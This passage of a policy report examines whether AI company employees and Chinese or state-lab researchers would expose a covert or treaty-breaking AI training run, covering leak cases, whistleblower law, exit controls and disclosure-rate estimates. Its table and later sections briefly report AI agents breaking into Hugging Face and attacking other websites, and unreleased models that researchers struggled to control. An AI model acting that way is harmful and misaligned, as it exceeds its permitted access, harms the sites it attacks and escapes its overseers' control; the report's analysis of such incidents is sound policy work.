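With enough junior researchers and cover jobs, a team of 200 is nearly as hard to pick out as a team of 30. But a project led by inexperienced people would make slower progress. The few senior researchers it still needed would be the most visible people in the field, and a treaty body could check on several hundred such people individually.

Even these checks would take time. Flerov had two years of missing papers as evidence. A modern observer might have to wait for a researcher to miss one or two annual conferences, and people are often slow to update their profiles. That may be soon enough to find a laboratory that has to work for years, especially if the missing researchers' movements help inspectors locate its data centre. The checks would not catch a covert team that needed only a few months, or a declared developer that used its existing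 staff to break the limit on training.

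## Do AI company employees disclose wrongdoing?

If a declared developer breaks a training limit with its existing staff, no researcher goes missing, so detection depends on an employee speaking up. AI company employees talk to outsiders, probably more freely than nuclear insiders did. Most of them talk to journalists anonymously, usually about rushed testing, harmful products or bad management. No employee appears to have exposed a breach of a legal limit on AI development, though until recently almost no such limits existed. Nearly all the evidence comes from American companies.

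### What employees have revealed

*Anonymous Sources*, by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, tracks 30 anonymous disclosures about AI companies between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI classes 16 of them as related to safety, but it uses the term loosely enough to include delays to OpenAI's Stargate data centres and the departure of half of xAI's founders. Only about six of the 16 describe unsafe products or skipped safety checks. The table lists some of these, along with older cases and two from 2026 that outsiders discovered.

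| What happened | When | When it became public | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without its safety board's approval | Late 2022 | June 2024 | A former OpenAI researcher told the *New York Times* | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
| A hacker copied details of OpenAI's technology | Early 2023 | July 2024 | Unnamed insiders told the *New York Times* | No known penalty |
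| OpenAI threatened the equity of departing staff who might criticise it | Until May 2024 | May 2024 | Former employees spoke to the press | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| OpenAI cut safety testing from months to days | By April 2025 | April 2025 | Eight people told the *Financial Times* | An outside tester backed the story |
| Meta's rules allowed "sensual" chatbot conversations with children | Until August 2025 | August 2025 | An employee gave Reuters an internal document | Meta changed the rules; the Senate investigated |
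| xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced child sexual abuse material | By September 2025 | September 2025 | Over 30 workers told Business Insider | Criminal investigations after a wider scandal |
| OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | July 2026 | July 2026 | Hugging Face detected and announced it | OpenAI locked away one of the models |
| OpenAI's agents attacked other websites | 2026 | September 2026 | Outside investigators and journalists | Members of Congress demanded details |

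The test in India comes closest to a broken safety rule. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board that was supposed to approve new models before release. About a year and a half after the test, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, revealed that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's approval. The board was a private arrangement, so skipping it broke no law. A report that late would have come too late to stop a training run.

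The hacking case gives a rough idea of how long AI employees can keep a secret. OpenAI's executives told the staff about the intrusion at a company meeting in April 2023, but chose not to tell the public or the police. Several hundred people therefore knew, and the story took about 15 months to reach a newspaper. If 400 people knew, Grimes's method gives a yearly disclosure rate of

ln 2 ÷ (400 × 1.25) = 0.0014,

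or about 1,400 per million people. That is about six times the rate for Dimona's plutonium plant. Like Grimes's own cases, this one is on the record only because somebody talked. Many of the employees may also have seen nothing wrong in keeping quiet.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a news story from November, points to a similar rate. It drew on more than two dozen people who knew about debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that researchers struggled to control, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies had about 16,000 employees in total that summer. If 24 of the sources worked there, this story alone implies about 1,500 disclosures per million employees. That estimate overcounts because some of the sources worked elsewhere, but it also leaves out employees who spoke to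 other journalists that year.

At 1,400 per million, the covert project with 200 informed insiders would have a 24 per cent chance of exposure within a year, and the declared developer with 70 would have about a 9 per cent chance. These chances are higher than the nuclear rates gave, but they probably overstate the chance of exposing a covert project, which would choose its staff more carefully. Exposing a deliberate violation would also be much riskier than what Mills's sources did, which was to describe a worry that their own executives had voiced in public.

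Employees have not always been the first to reveal serious safety failures. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face had contained the July break-in and gone to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, so OpenAI's staff could hardly have warned anyone sooner. Koch (2026), who works with AI whistleblowers and is a critic of OpenAI, says in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the company kept at least one later incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. If the account is right, some employees knew and none went public during those weeks, which is about as long as a prohibited training run might last.

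Reports with documents or several witnesses have had the clearest effects. Meta confirmed that the chatbot rules were real and rewrote them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, corroborated the story about OpenAI's shortened testing. AIWI also counts a French police raid on xAI's offices among the results of a *Washington Post* story in February 2026, but the raid would probably have happened anyway, because French prosecutors had been investigating xAI's social network, X, for a year by then.

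Leaks about products and personnel are just as common. Engineers at Meta told reporters in 2025 that the company's largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was not ready, and people involved in Stargate described its stalled deals. Such leaks could help a treaty body, because inspectors who learn that a company is struggling to finish an enormous model also learn that it has been training one. But they don't show that employees would report wrongdoing, since most of the leakers weren't accusing anyone of a violation.

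### Two public letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and asked for an anonymous way to reach company boards, regulators and independent experts. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Most of the named signatories AIWI lists are former employees. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for giving few details of what OpenAI had done wrong. The letter itself disclosed little, but Kokotajlo, one of its signatories, told the *New York Times* about the India test at the same time.

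A much larger group published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in. According to the full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories believed that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

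akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the day it appeared. It had 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The number had passed 1,300 by 4 August, according to Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). An early count that thezvi quotes puts the share of employees who signed at 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably slightly too high, because some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind.

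Signing this letter took much less courage than exposing an employer. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. It didn't accuse any company of breaking a rule or reveal confidential facts. Yet nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse, but the number of anonymous signatories suggests that many AI workers are cautious even when their bosses agree with them.

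The letter is better evidence that employees would see an international agreement as legitimate. An employee who thinks governments should be able to slow AI development is more likely to object if their company secretly ignores a limit. That support may not extend to every limit. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, so some might think a strict ban was a mistake and feel little duty to report a breach.

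The signatories also include people who would not know about a violation, such as a recruiter and several sales staff, as well as many leading researchers. If the declared developer's 70 informed insiders had signed at Anthropic's rate, about seven would have signed, or two at OpenAI's rate. No one knows how many of those would go on to report their own employer.

### The cost of speaking

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned in early September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through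 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites sources close to the talks who said the resignation was a main reason senators from both parties began working on an AI safety bill.

Other public departures have come with general warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that Sharma did not say exactly why he was leaving. In October David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, criticised the company's culture and called for safety standards like those of the nuclear industry, according to KLVI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Such warnings are too general for inspectors to check, but they identify people worth interviewing. Someone who would not volunteer a company secret might confirm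 one when questioned, especially if a treaty made it lawful to answer.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, reported on 1 October 2026, could discourage employees from talking even to approved outsiders. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, says the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of passing information to an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been a contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring, and said the shared materials contained no sensitive details. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

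OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers fear that their colleagues will now be less willing to speak out. Inspectors at a declared developer would rely on people in much the same position as Korbak. If such people can lose their jobs in a dispute over what they were allowed to share, the treaty needs to specify in advance what they may share.

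A similar dispute followed two dismissals in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive.

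Employees who stay anonymous also run a growing risk that their employer will identify them. AIWI cites a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's emails, documents and internal messages. The team gave it news stories about the company, and it searched for employees who had seen the leaked information. Such a tool would work best against an insider who revealed something that only a few colleagues knew, which is the kind of information a treaty body would want.

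Employees often can't prove that a company fired them for speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, weeks after objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing over a dismissal that Kim blames on efforts to make Grok safer, according to Developments Today's *A whistleblower-style case is putting internal AI safety culture under a spotlight*. Dismissals and lawsuits make the news, but nobody has counted the employees who raised a concern and kept their jobs.

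### Whom the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws in the United States mostly protect people who report illegal activity. They gave the signatories of the 2024 letter little protection, because the risks the signatories feared were not illegal. Legislators have since written rules specifically for AI.

| Rule | Status | Who is covered | Which reports | Would a treaty breach count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
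| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 itself | Only if it also met one of those tests |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill in August 2026 | AI employees; a 2026 version adds contractors | A substantial and specific danger, or a breach of federal law | Yes, if it was dangerous enough or Congress had made it illegal |
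| EU whistleblower directive | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Only if it also broke one of those laws |

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, 2025), requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates and tell its directors about reports every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). Employees can also report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. These recipients do not include journalists or an international inspectorate.

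SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out most of the people who might notice a violation. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed the group the law covers. An engineer who keeps a training run going would probably not qualify, because managing safety risks isn't part of the job. The danger must also meet a threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a developer let a permitted ten-day run continue for 14 days, an employee could hardly argue that the extra four days put 50 people at risk.

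SB 53 also applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whereas the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is 10^24. A start-up could train a model with fifty times the treaty limit without its employees having any protection under SB 53.

The best-known alleged breach of SB 53 so far came to light without a whistleblower. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the act by releasing a coding model, an accusation OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). SB 53 may not last in its present form. A House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*), and a Senate draft would also override them (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington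 block unsafe models*).

The federal bill would protect more disclosures. To be protected, an employee would need only a reasonable belief that there was a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example of why it is needed. Under existing law, it is unclear whether an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the danger and warned the government would have been protected.

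Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A listed company that secretly broke a treaty would probably be hiding a serious financial risk from its investors, so an employee could report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission even if no AI law applied.

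The European directive covers the widest range of people, including data centre contractors and former employees. They can report to a public authority, and can go to the press if the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent. But the AI Act mainly governs AI that companies sell or put into use in the EU, and it exempts most research before that point. A company that trained a prohibited model and kept it for internal use might therefore break the treaty without breaking the AI Act. Governments could close most of these gaps by writing the treaty's limits into domestic law and adding treaty inspectors to the people employees may report to.

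### Motives on both sides

Fear of catastrophe is probably the strongest reason for AI employees to report wrongdoing, and it is more common in AI than in most industries. Coxon and several of Mills's sources think the technology could escape human control. A nuclear engineer could believe that a bomb would never be used, but an AI researcher with these fears may think that the prohibited training run itself endangers people, including the researcher and their family.

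AI researchers can also afford to lose a job more easily than most workers. The leading ones are paid extremely well, and rival companies compete to hire them. AIWI's collection of 22 whistleblower cases includes people who later founded organisations and others who stayed at their companies. These are mostly prominent people, though, and a less senior engineer with a reputation for leaking might find it harder to get hired. A ban on frontier research would weaken this advantage for everyone by leaving fewer lawful jobs to move to.

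Equity can make an employee more or less independent. Someone who has already sold shares worth millions can live without a salary, but an employee still waiting to receive shares would lose them by leaving, and anyone who holds a large stake loses money if a scandal cuts the share price. In 2024 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. AIWI reports that OpenAI then released most former employees from such promises and that Anthropic dropped similar terms.

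AI companies that have dropped their rules against criticizing them still use confidentiality agreements. These agreements legitimately protect information such as training methods, which rivals would pay for. But an employee may not know whether the size of a training run is a trade secret or evidence they can lawfully report. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. Nobody has announced an outcome.

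Employees often raise a concern inside the company first, out of loyalty. Many safety researchers took their jobs because they wanted careful people to build the most powerful systems, and going public could damage the company they trust most. Reporting internally may be a sensible way to get a faulty test fixed, but if executives ordered the violation, they learn from the report that somebody has noticed.

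The race between companies gives frightened employees another reason to keep quiet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that progress may have to slow, and that any company would lose too much by slowing down alone. An employee who believes this can think their own company is reckless and still not want a worse one to take the lead. A treaty that bound every competitor would remove much of this reason for silence, unless employees suspected the others of cheating, as Alibek did in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

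## Would insiders speak in China or in a state-run laboratory?

Insiders at a Chinese AI company, or in a state-run laboratory anywhere, would probably speak less readily than the American company employees described so far. A company can fire a researcher who talks, but a government can also imprison them, search their phone and stop them from leaving the country. China has laws that allow all three, and in 2026 it began to control the foreign travel of leading AI staff at private firms. But the United States imposes several of the same controls on people who do classified work, so the difference between the two countries would shrink if American AI research became classified.

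### Secrecy law in China

China's State Secrets Law, which the legislature revised in February 2024, covers secrets in science and technology. If an authorised body classified a covert AI project, the law would govern whom the project hired and what they could do afterwards. The Chinese text, reproduced in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), requires employers to vet anyone they hire for a secret post. Recruits must have good political character, take secrecy training and sign a pledge. Employers must limit each secret to the smallest group whose work requires it, and name those people individually where they can. Compartmentalization is therefore a legal duty in China, and a project that followed the law closely would have few informed insiders.

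Someone who did understand the project would struggle to tell anyone safely. Chinese law forbids people to mention state secrets in private conversation or correspondence. Internet companies must block any post they suspect of leaking a secret, keep the records and report it to the authorities. If an insider posted on a Chinese platform, the police might find out before many people had read the post.

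Resigning wouldn't solve the problem. People in secret posts need approval to travel abroad, and for a period after they leave the job, the rules restrict both their travel and their choice of employer. Chinese secrecy guidance generally sets this period at three to five years for those with the most sensitive knowledge, far longer than a training run. The 2010 state secrets law already required travel approval, although WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a law firm's briefing, describes the requirement as new. The revision added the travel limits for people who have left.

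The revision also introduced "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. WilmerHale worries that officials could stretch the term to cover ordinary business research, but Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* says the term mainly concerns government staff. The wording supports this second reading, because the rule applies to state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets. A state laboratory would therefore fall under the rule, while an AI company with no classified work probably would not.

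The vagueness still matters to an insider, because a technician might not know whether the number of chips in a building is a state secret, a work secret or neither. If the technician reveals the number and the police open a case, the secrecy authorities decide whether it was a state secret.

### When reporting counts as spying

An insider who reported a violation to a treaty body could also face charges of espionage. *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), China Daily's official English text of the 2023 revision, defines spying to include illegally providing documents or data "related to national security or interests" in collusion with an overseas organisation. The definition isn't limited to state secrets or intelligence agencies, so read literally it could cover reports to an international inspectorate. Because it applies only when the material is provided "illegally",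 China could exempt these reports by passing a law that made them legal. Without such a law, the treaty would encourage insiders to make reports that China could prosecute as espionage.

In a bulletin for American companies, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC 2023) warned that Chinese officials could consider almost any document relevant to national security. The agency's job inclines it to be suspicious of China, but the law does leave the terms undefined.

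The Counterespionage Law also makes it risky to confide in a colleague. Citizens must report any espionage they discover, and the state rewards those who do. State security staff can examine phones and computers with a senior officer's approval, and people they question during an investigation must answer. Portnoy's condition of a safe channel is hard to meet when the insider's colleagues are legally required to report the conversation.

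Under China's criminal law, someone who gives state secrets to a foreign organisation can be imprisoned for life, or sentenced to death if the harm is especially grave. In 2016 Chinese state television reported a death sentence for Huang Yu, a computer technician who had worked at an institute that handled codes. He had sold about 150,000 documents to a foreign intelligence agency over nearly a decade. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. These cases show that foreign agencies have recruited Chinese insiders, one of whom sold documents for years, but a researcher with no wish to be a spy might stay silent for fear of such punishments.

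### Permission to travel

Several insiders who exposed weapons programmes talked only once they were abroad, and China has now tightened its control over who can leave. A new exit and entry regulation from its State Council, or cabinet, came into force on 15 September 2026, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026).

The *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), published in translation by Sinocism, gives officials two powers that could affect AI researchers. Officials can stop citizens from leaving China, with no maximum period specified, if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. They can also impose an exit ban of six months to three years on people who return to China after illegal acts abroad that harmed national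 security or interests. Officials need not tell the person about either ban if doing so might affect national security.

The second power could deter a researcher from speaking to inspectors at a foreign conference if they planned to return home. Embassies and provincial governments can judge what the researcher did abroad, according to Human Rights in China's weekly briefing (HRIC, 2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how widely China applies the rules only when cases appear (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

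China's new regulation lets officials stop engineers from leaving the country only if they have broken a rule. Some coverage exaggerates the change. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) says officials can hold back engineers whose expertise threatens technological security. An older power is more dangerous for an insider with secrets. Since 2023, the Counterespionage Law has let the state security ministry stop any citizen from leaving if they might harm national security once abroad, even if they have done nothing wrong.

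China seems to have introduced the controls on AI staff without publishing a rule. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that government agencies had told some startup founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to seek approval before travelling abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), which carries the full report, explains that China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies. Some AI engineers at private firms previously had to report their trips but did not always need permission.

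Employers may also hold some researchers' passports. Prior credits The Information, a technology news site, with reporting that DeepSeek staff had to hand theirs over. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says the practice has spread and cites Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's May report mentions passports only for state enterprises. The evidence that researchers need approval to travel is therefore better than the evidence that confiscation is widespread.

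In September Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary of that report, this is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of everyone on the list. Even so, a researcher whose family can't leave has a strong reason not to speak abroad, and Scher's proposal to offer asylum to whistleblowers' families would be of little use to that researcher.

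China seems to restrict AI researchers' travel partly to stop them from talking to foreigners. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* cites a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that officials feared AI experts abroad might reveal how far China had progressed, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. At that point the government only advised against US travel, but about a year later it required approval for travel.

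### Whether the list gives anything away

Exit controls could also help outsiders by showing which people the government considers important. Bloomberg's sources said officials choose people based on their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. A foreign intelligence agency that obtained the list of restricted people would know whom to watch. Even without the list, an agency might notice who suddenly declines invitations abroad, or whose family cancels a holiday.

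Suppose that outsiders follow 5,000 Chinese AI researchers and that 200 of them work on a covert project. A researcher chosen at random has a 4 per cent chance of being in the project. If the government has a list of 1,000 researchers whose travel it controls, including 150 from the project, the chance for someone on the list is 15 per cent, which is a useful improvement. But if the list grows to 4,000 and includes 190 of the project's staff, the chance falls to just under 5 per cent, hardly better than choosing at random.

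Officials reportedly plan to add more people to the list. A long list has a drawback for China, because ambitious engineers may emigrate before they become important enough to need permission, as Bloomberg notes. But it would also hide a covert project's staff among thousands of people at ordinary companies. The list would be most revealing if the authorities suddenly added a group of specialists in the same narrow field soon after a treaty took effect.

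### Chinese insiders who have spoken

Some Chinese insiders have spoken despite all this. The best-known case in AI concerns Huawei's Pangu models. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI published a statistical comparison and argued that one Pangu model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it, and its defenders replied that the same method found strong similarities between unrelated models. An anonymous author who claimed to work on the Pangu team then posted an account on GitHub, an American code-sharing site, alleging that colleagues had retrained rival models and presented them as Huawei's own.

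The author tried to prove their identity by naming managers and describing internal reorganisations. These details suggest that they knew the laboratory well, but a former employee could have known them too. No journalist is known to have confirmed who wrote the post, which included no internal files to support its personal account. Outsiders could at least check the post against the published models, but they could not check a report about a covert project this way because its models would also be secret.

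The Pangu post shows that a Chinese AI worker, or someone close to one, was willing to accuse a politically important company in public. But the alleged victims were Huawei's customers and Alibaba. The government had no obvious reason to treat the story as a state secret, so the author probably risked less than someone exposing a military project would.

A leak in February 2024 came closer to the state's own secrets. Somebody posted on GitHub hundreds of internal documents from i-Soon, a company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and security agencies. Two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the leak was real and that the police were investigating. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who may have been an outsider who broke into the company's systems. Like Vanunu's photographs, the documents were detailed enough for experts to assess without knowing who supplied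 them.

Both disclosures appeared on GitHub because it is generally accessible in China. The country's censors block most major foreign news sites but usually leave GitHub open because Chinese programmers depend on it. AI researchers use it every day, which gives them an advantage over nuclear workers, who had no daily contact with a foreign publishing platform. A covert project could remove this advantage by keeping staff on a network with no internet connection.

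Chinese doctors have taken greater risks. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, revealed that Beijing hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. He wrote to Chinese television stations, which did not broadcast the story, and then *Time* magazine published it. The government dismissed the health minister within two weeks. It detained Jiang the following year over a letter about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and later stopped him from travelling to the United States to collect an award. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat about a new illness. Screenshots spread, and the police made him sign a reprimand.

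Jiang and Li spoke because they thought people were in immediate danger. An AI researcher who believed a training run could end in catastrophe might feel the same. But many hospital staff could see the patients, while only a few people might understand what a covert AI project was doing. Jiang also needed a foreign magazine to get his information to the public.

Many Chinese AI researchers, including the 80 DeepSeek authors who had worked or studied in the United States, have former colleagues abroad who could pass information on. Foreign colleagues don't always speak up, though. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui secretly edited the genes of human embryos, leading to the birth of twin girls. Several American scientists knew of the plan or the pregnancy beforehand. Some advised him against it, and one, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, wrote that he disapproved and did not want to hear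 more, but none of them told the public. *MIT Technology Review* broke the story after finding documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. A treaty body would also have to give foreign colleagues a clear place to report.

### Classified work in the West

An American researcher in a secret government project would face many of the same controls. The main difference is that some institutions independent of the government might still listen to the researcher and act.

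| Control | Secret post in China | Cleared post in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Vetting of political character; secrecy pledge | Background check, including foreign contacts; lifelong secrecy agreement |
| Private travel abroad | Needs approval; border officers can stop the traveller | Needs approval; an unapproved trip can cost the person their clearance |
| After leaving | Limits on travel and new jobs, often for years | No general travel ban; government review of writing about the work |
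| Worst penalty for telling a foreign state | Death | Death, in a few circumstances |
| Lawful channels | Party and state bodies | Inspectors general and committees of Congress |
| Press | Censored | Free to publish most leaks |

The penalties for talking to journalists are also heavy. Under the Espionage Act, an American who leaks defence secrets can get up to ten years in prison for each offence, and can't argue in court that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, a contractor who gave a news site a classified report about Russian election hacking, was sentenced to more than five years. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who posted secret documents in an online chat group, was sentenced to 15 years. Britain's Official Secrets Act doesn't allow a public-interest defence either.

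American intelligence staff can lawfully take a complaint to an inspector general, who can pass it to Congress. This worked in 2019, though slowly, when a CIA officer complained about President Trump's 25 July telephone call to the president of Ukraine. The officer filed the complaint on 12 August, but the acting head of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, and the public did not read it until 26 September, two months after the call.

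Thomas Drake, one of the NSA employees who warned about surveillance before Snowden, took part in a complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and although the case collapsed, it ended his career. An executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide a violation of the law, which might include a treaty breach. But the order does not allow an employee to decide that the rule applies and contact an international inspectorate.

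Snowden's case supports both sides of the argument about whether cleared workers would speak out. Government vetting and monitoring did not stop him from copying documents about PRISM and other programmes while he worked for a contractor in Hawaii. He told his employer that he needed medical leave, flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and gave the documents to journalists, who published their first stories in June. But PRISM had run for about six years by then, and nobody else who knew about it had given the public proof. Snowden also needed to be able to fly abroad. Since 2017 the United States has required people with clearances to get approval for private trips abroad, but a determined leaker could ignore that rule more easily than a Chinese researcher could pass a border check.

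### If Washington ran the project

These rules would matter most if the US government took charge of frontier AI research. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired earlier that year, forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would be running such a project by 2027 or 2028. He expected its core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

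That is close to the size of the covert project imagined earlier, which had 200 informed insiders. They would all have clearances, and some might live near the laboratory, as the staff of Los Alamos did. American AI researchers who now talk to the *Financial Times* about shortened safety tests would risk prison for describing the same tests if they worked there.

The closest thing to an official programme so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It aims to speed up scientific research by linking national laboratories' computers and data with AI. The order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission isn't a secret effort to build a frontier model, and private companies openly take part.

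Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a government project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), saying that a race led by Washington would provoke China into countermeasures. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025), both governments tighten their control over AI development. China gathers its best researchers at a guarded site beside a nuclear power station, and an American whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about a dangerous model. No Chinese insider does anything similar. The scenario is not evidence, but it reflects a common expectation that leaks would come from the American side.

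### What an unequal risk of exposure does to a treaty

The table applies the earlier disclosure rates to a covert project with 200 informed insiders to show how much a rival government could learn from their silence. It assumes that the rival initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the project exists and then hears nothing for two years.

| Insiders as talkative as | Disclosures per million informed insiders per year | Chance of exposure in two years | Remaining suspicion after silence |
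|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff who knew of the 2023 hack | 1,400 | 43% | 12.5% |
| NSA staff, if 300 knew of PRISM | 400 | 15% | 17.5% |
| Workers in Dimona's plutonium plant | 235 | 9% | 18.5% |
| People who can never speak | 0 | 0% | 20% |

There is no good estimate of the rate for a secret Chinese AI project. The long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests it could be close to the rate in the bottom row.

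If American AI research stayed in private companies while China moved its own into guarded laboratories, the treaty would be unequal. China's leaders could be somewhat reassured if no American employees reported violations, but American leaders would learn almost nothing from the silence of Chinese employees. American companies would also have more reason to fear exposure if they cheated. Opponents in the US Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, could fairly say that it bound the United States more tightly than China.

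The gap would be much smaller between two secret state projects. On these figures, after two years of silence, suspicion would be 17.5 per cent for a project as leaky as PRISM, compared with 20 per cent for a country where nobody can speak. That difference is probably too small to change a rival government's decisions. Beijing might also assume that any American violation would be classified, in which case the openness of people at OpenAI would do little to reassure it.

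American AI employees already talk to the press and China already restricts its researchers, and both would continue without a treaty. The United States should therefore compare a treaty under which it might miss some Chinese violations with having no limits on China. The unequal risk of exposure is a strong reason to refuse the treaty only if a single hidden project could give China a decisive lead, or if the treaty depended on insiders to reveal what chip monitoring and inspections missed.

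China could narrow the gap by letting selected researchers travel abroad with their families to meet inspectors. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors a similar right to take Iraqi scientists and their relatives out of the country for interviews, but no such interview had taken place when the invasion began four months later. Under an AI treaty, refusals to let researchers travel would at least make obstruction visible. If inspectors invited 50 named researchers to Geneva each year and the same five never received permission to go, the other treaty members would know which researchers to ask about.

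## What happens when AI systems do most of the research?

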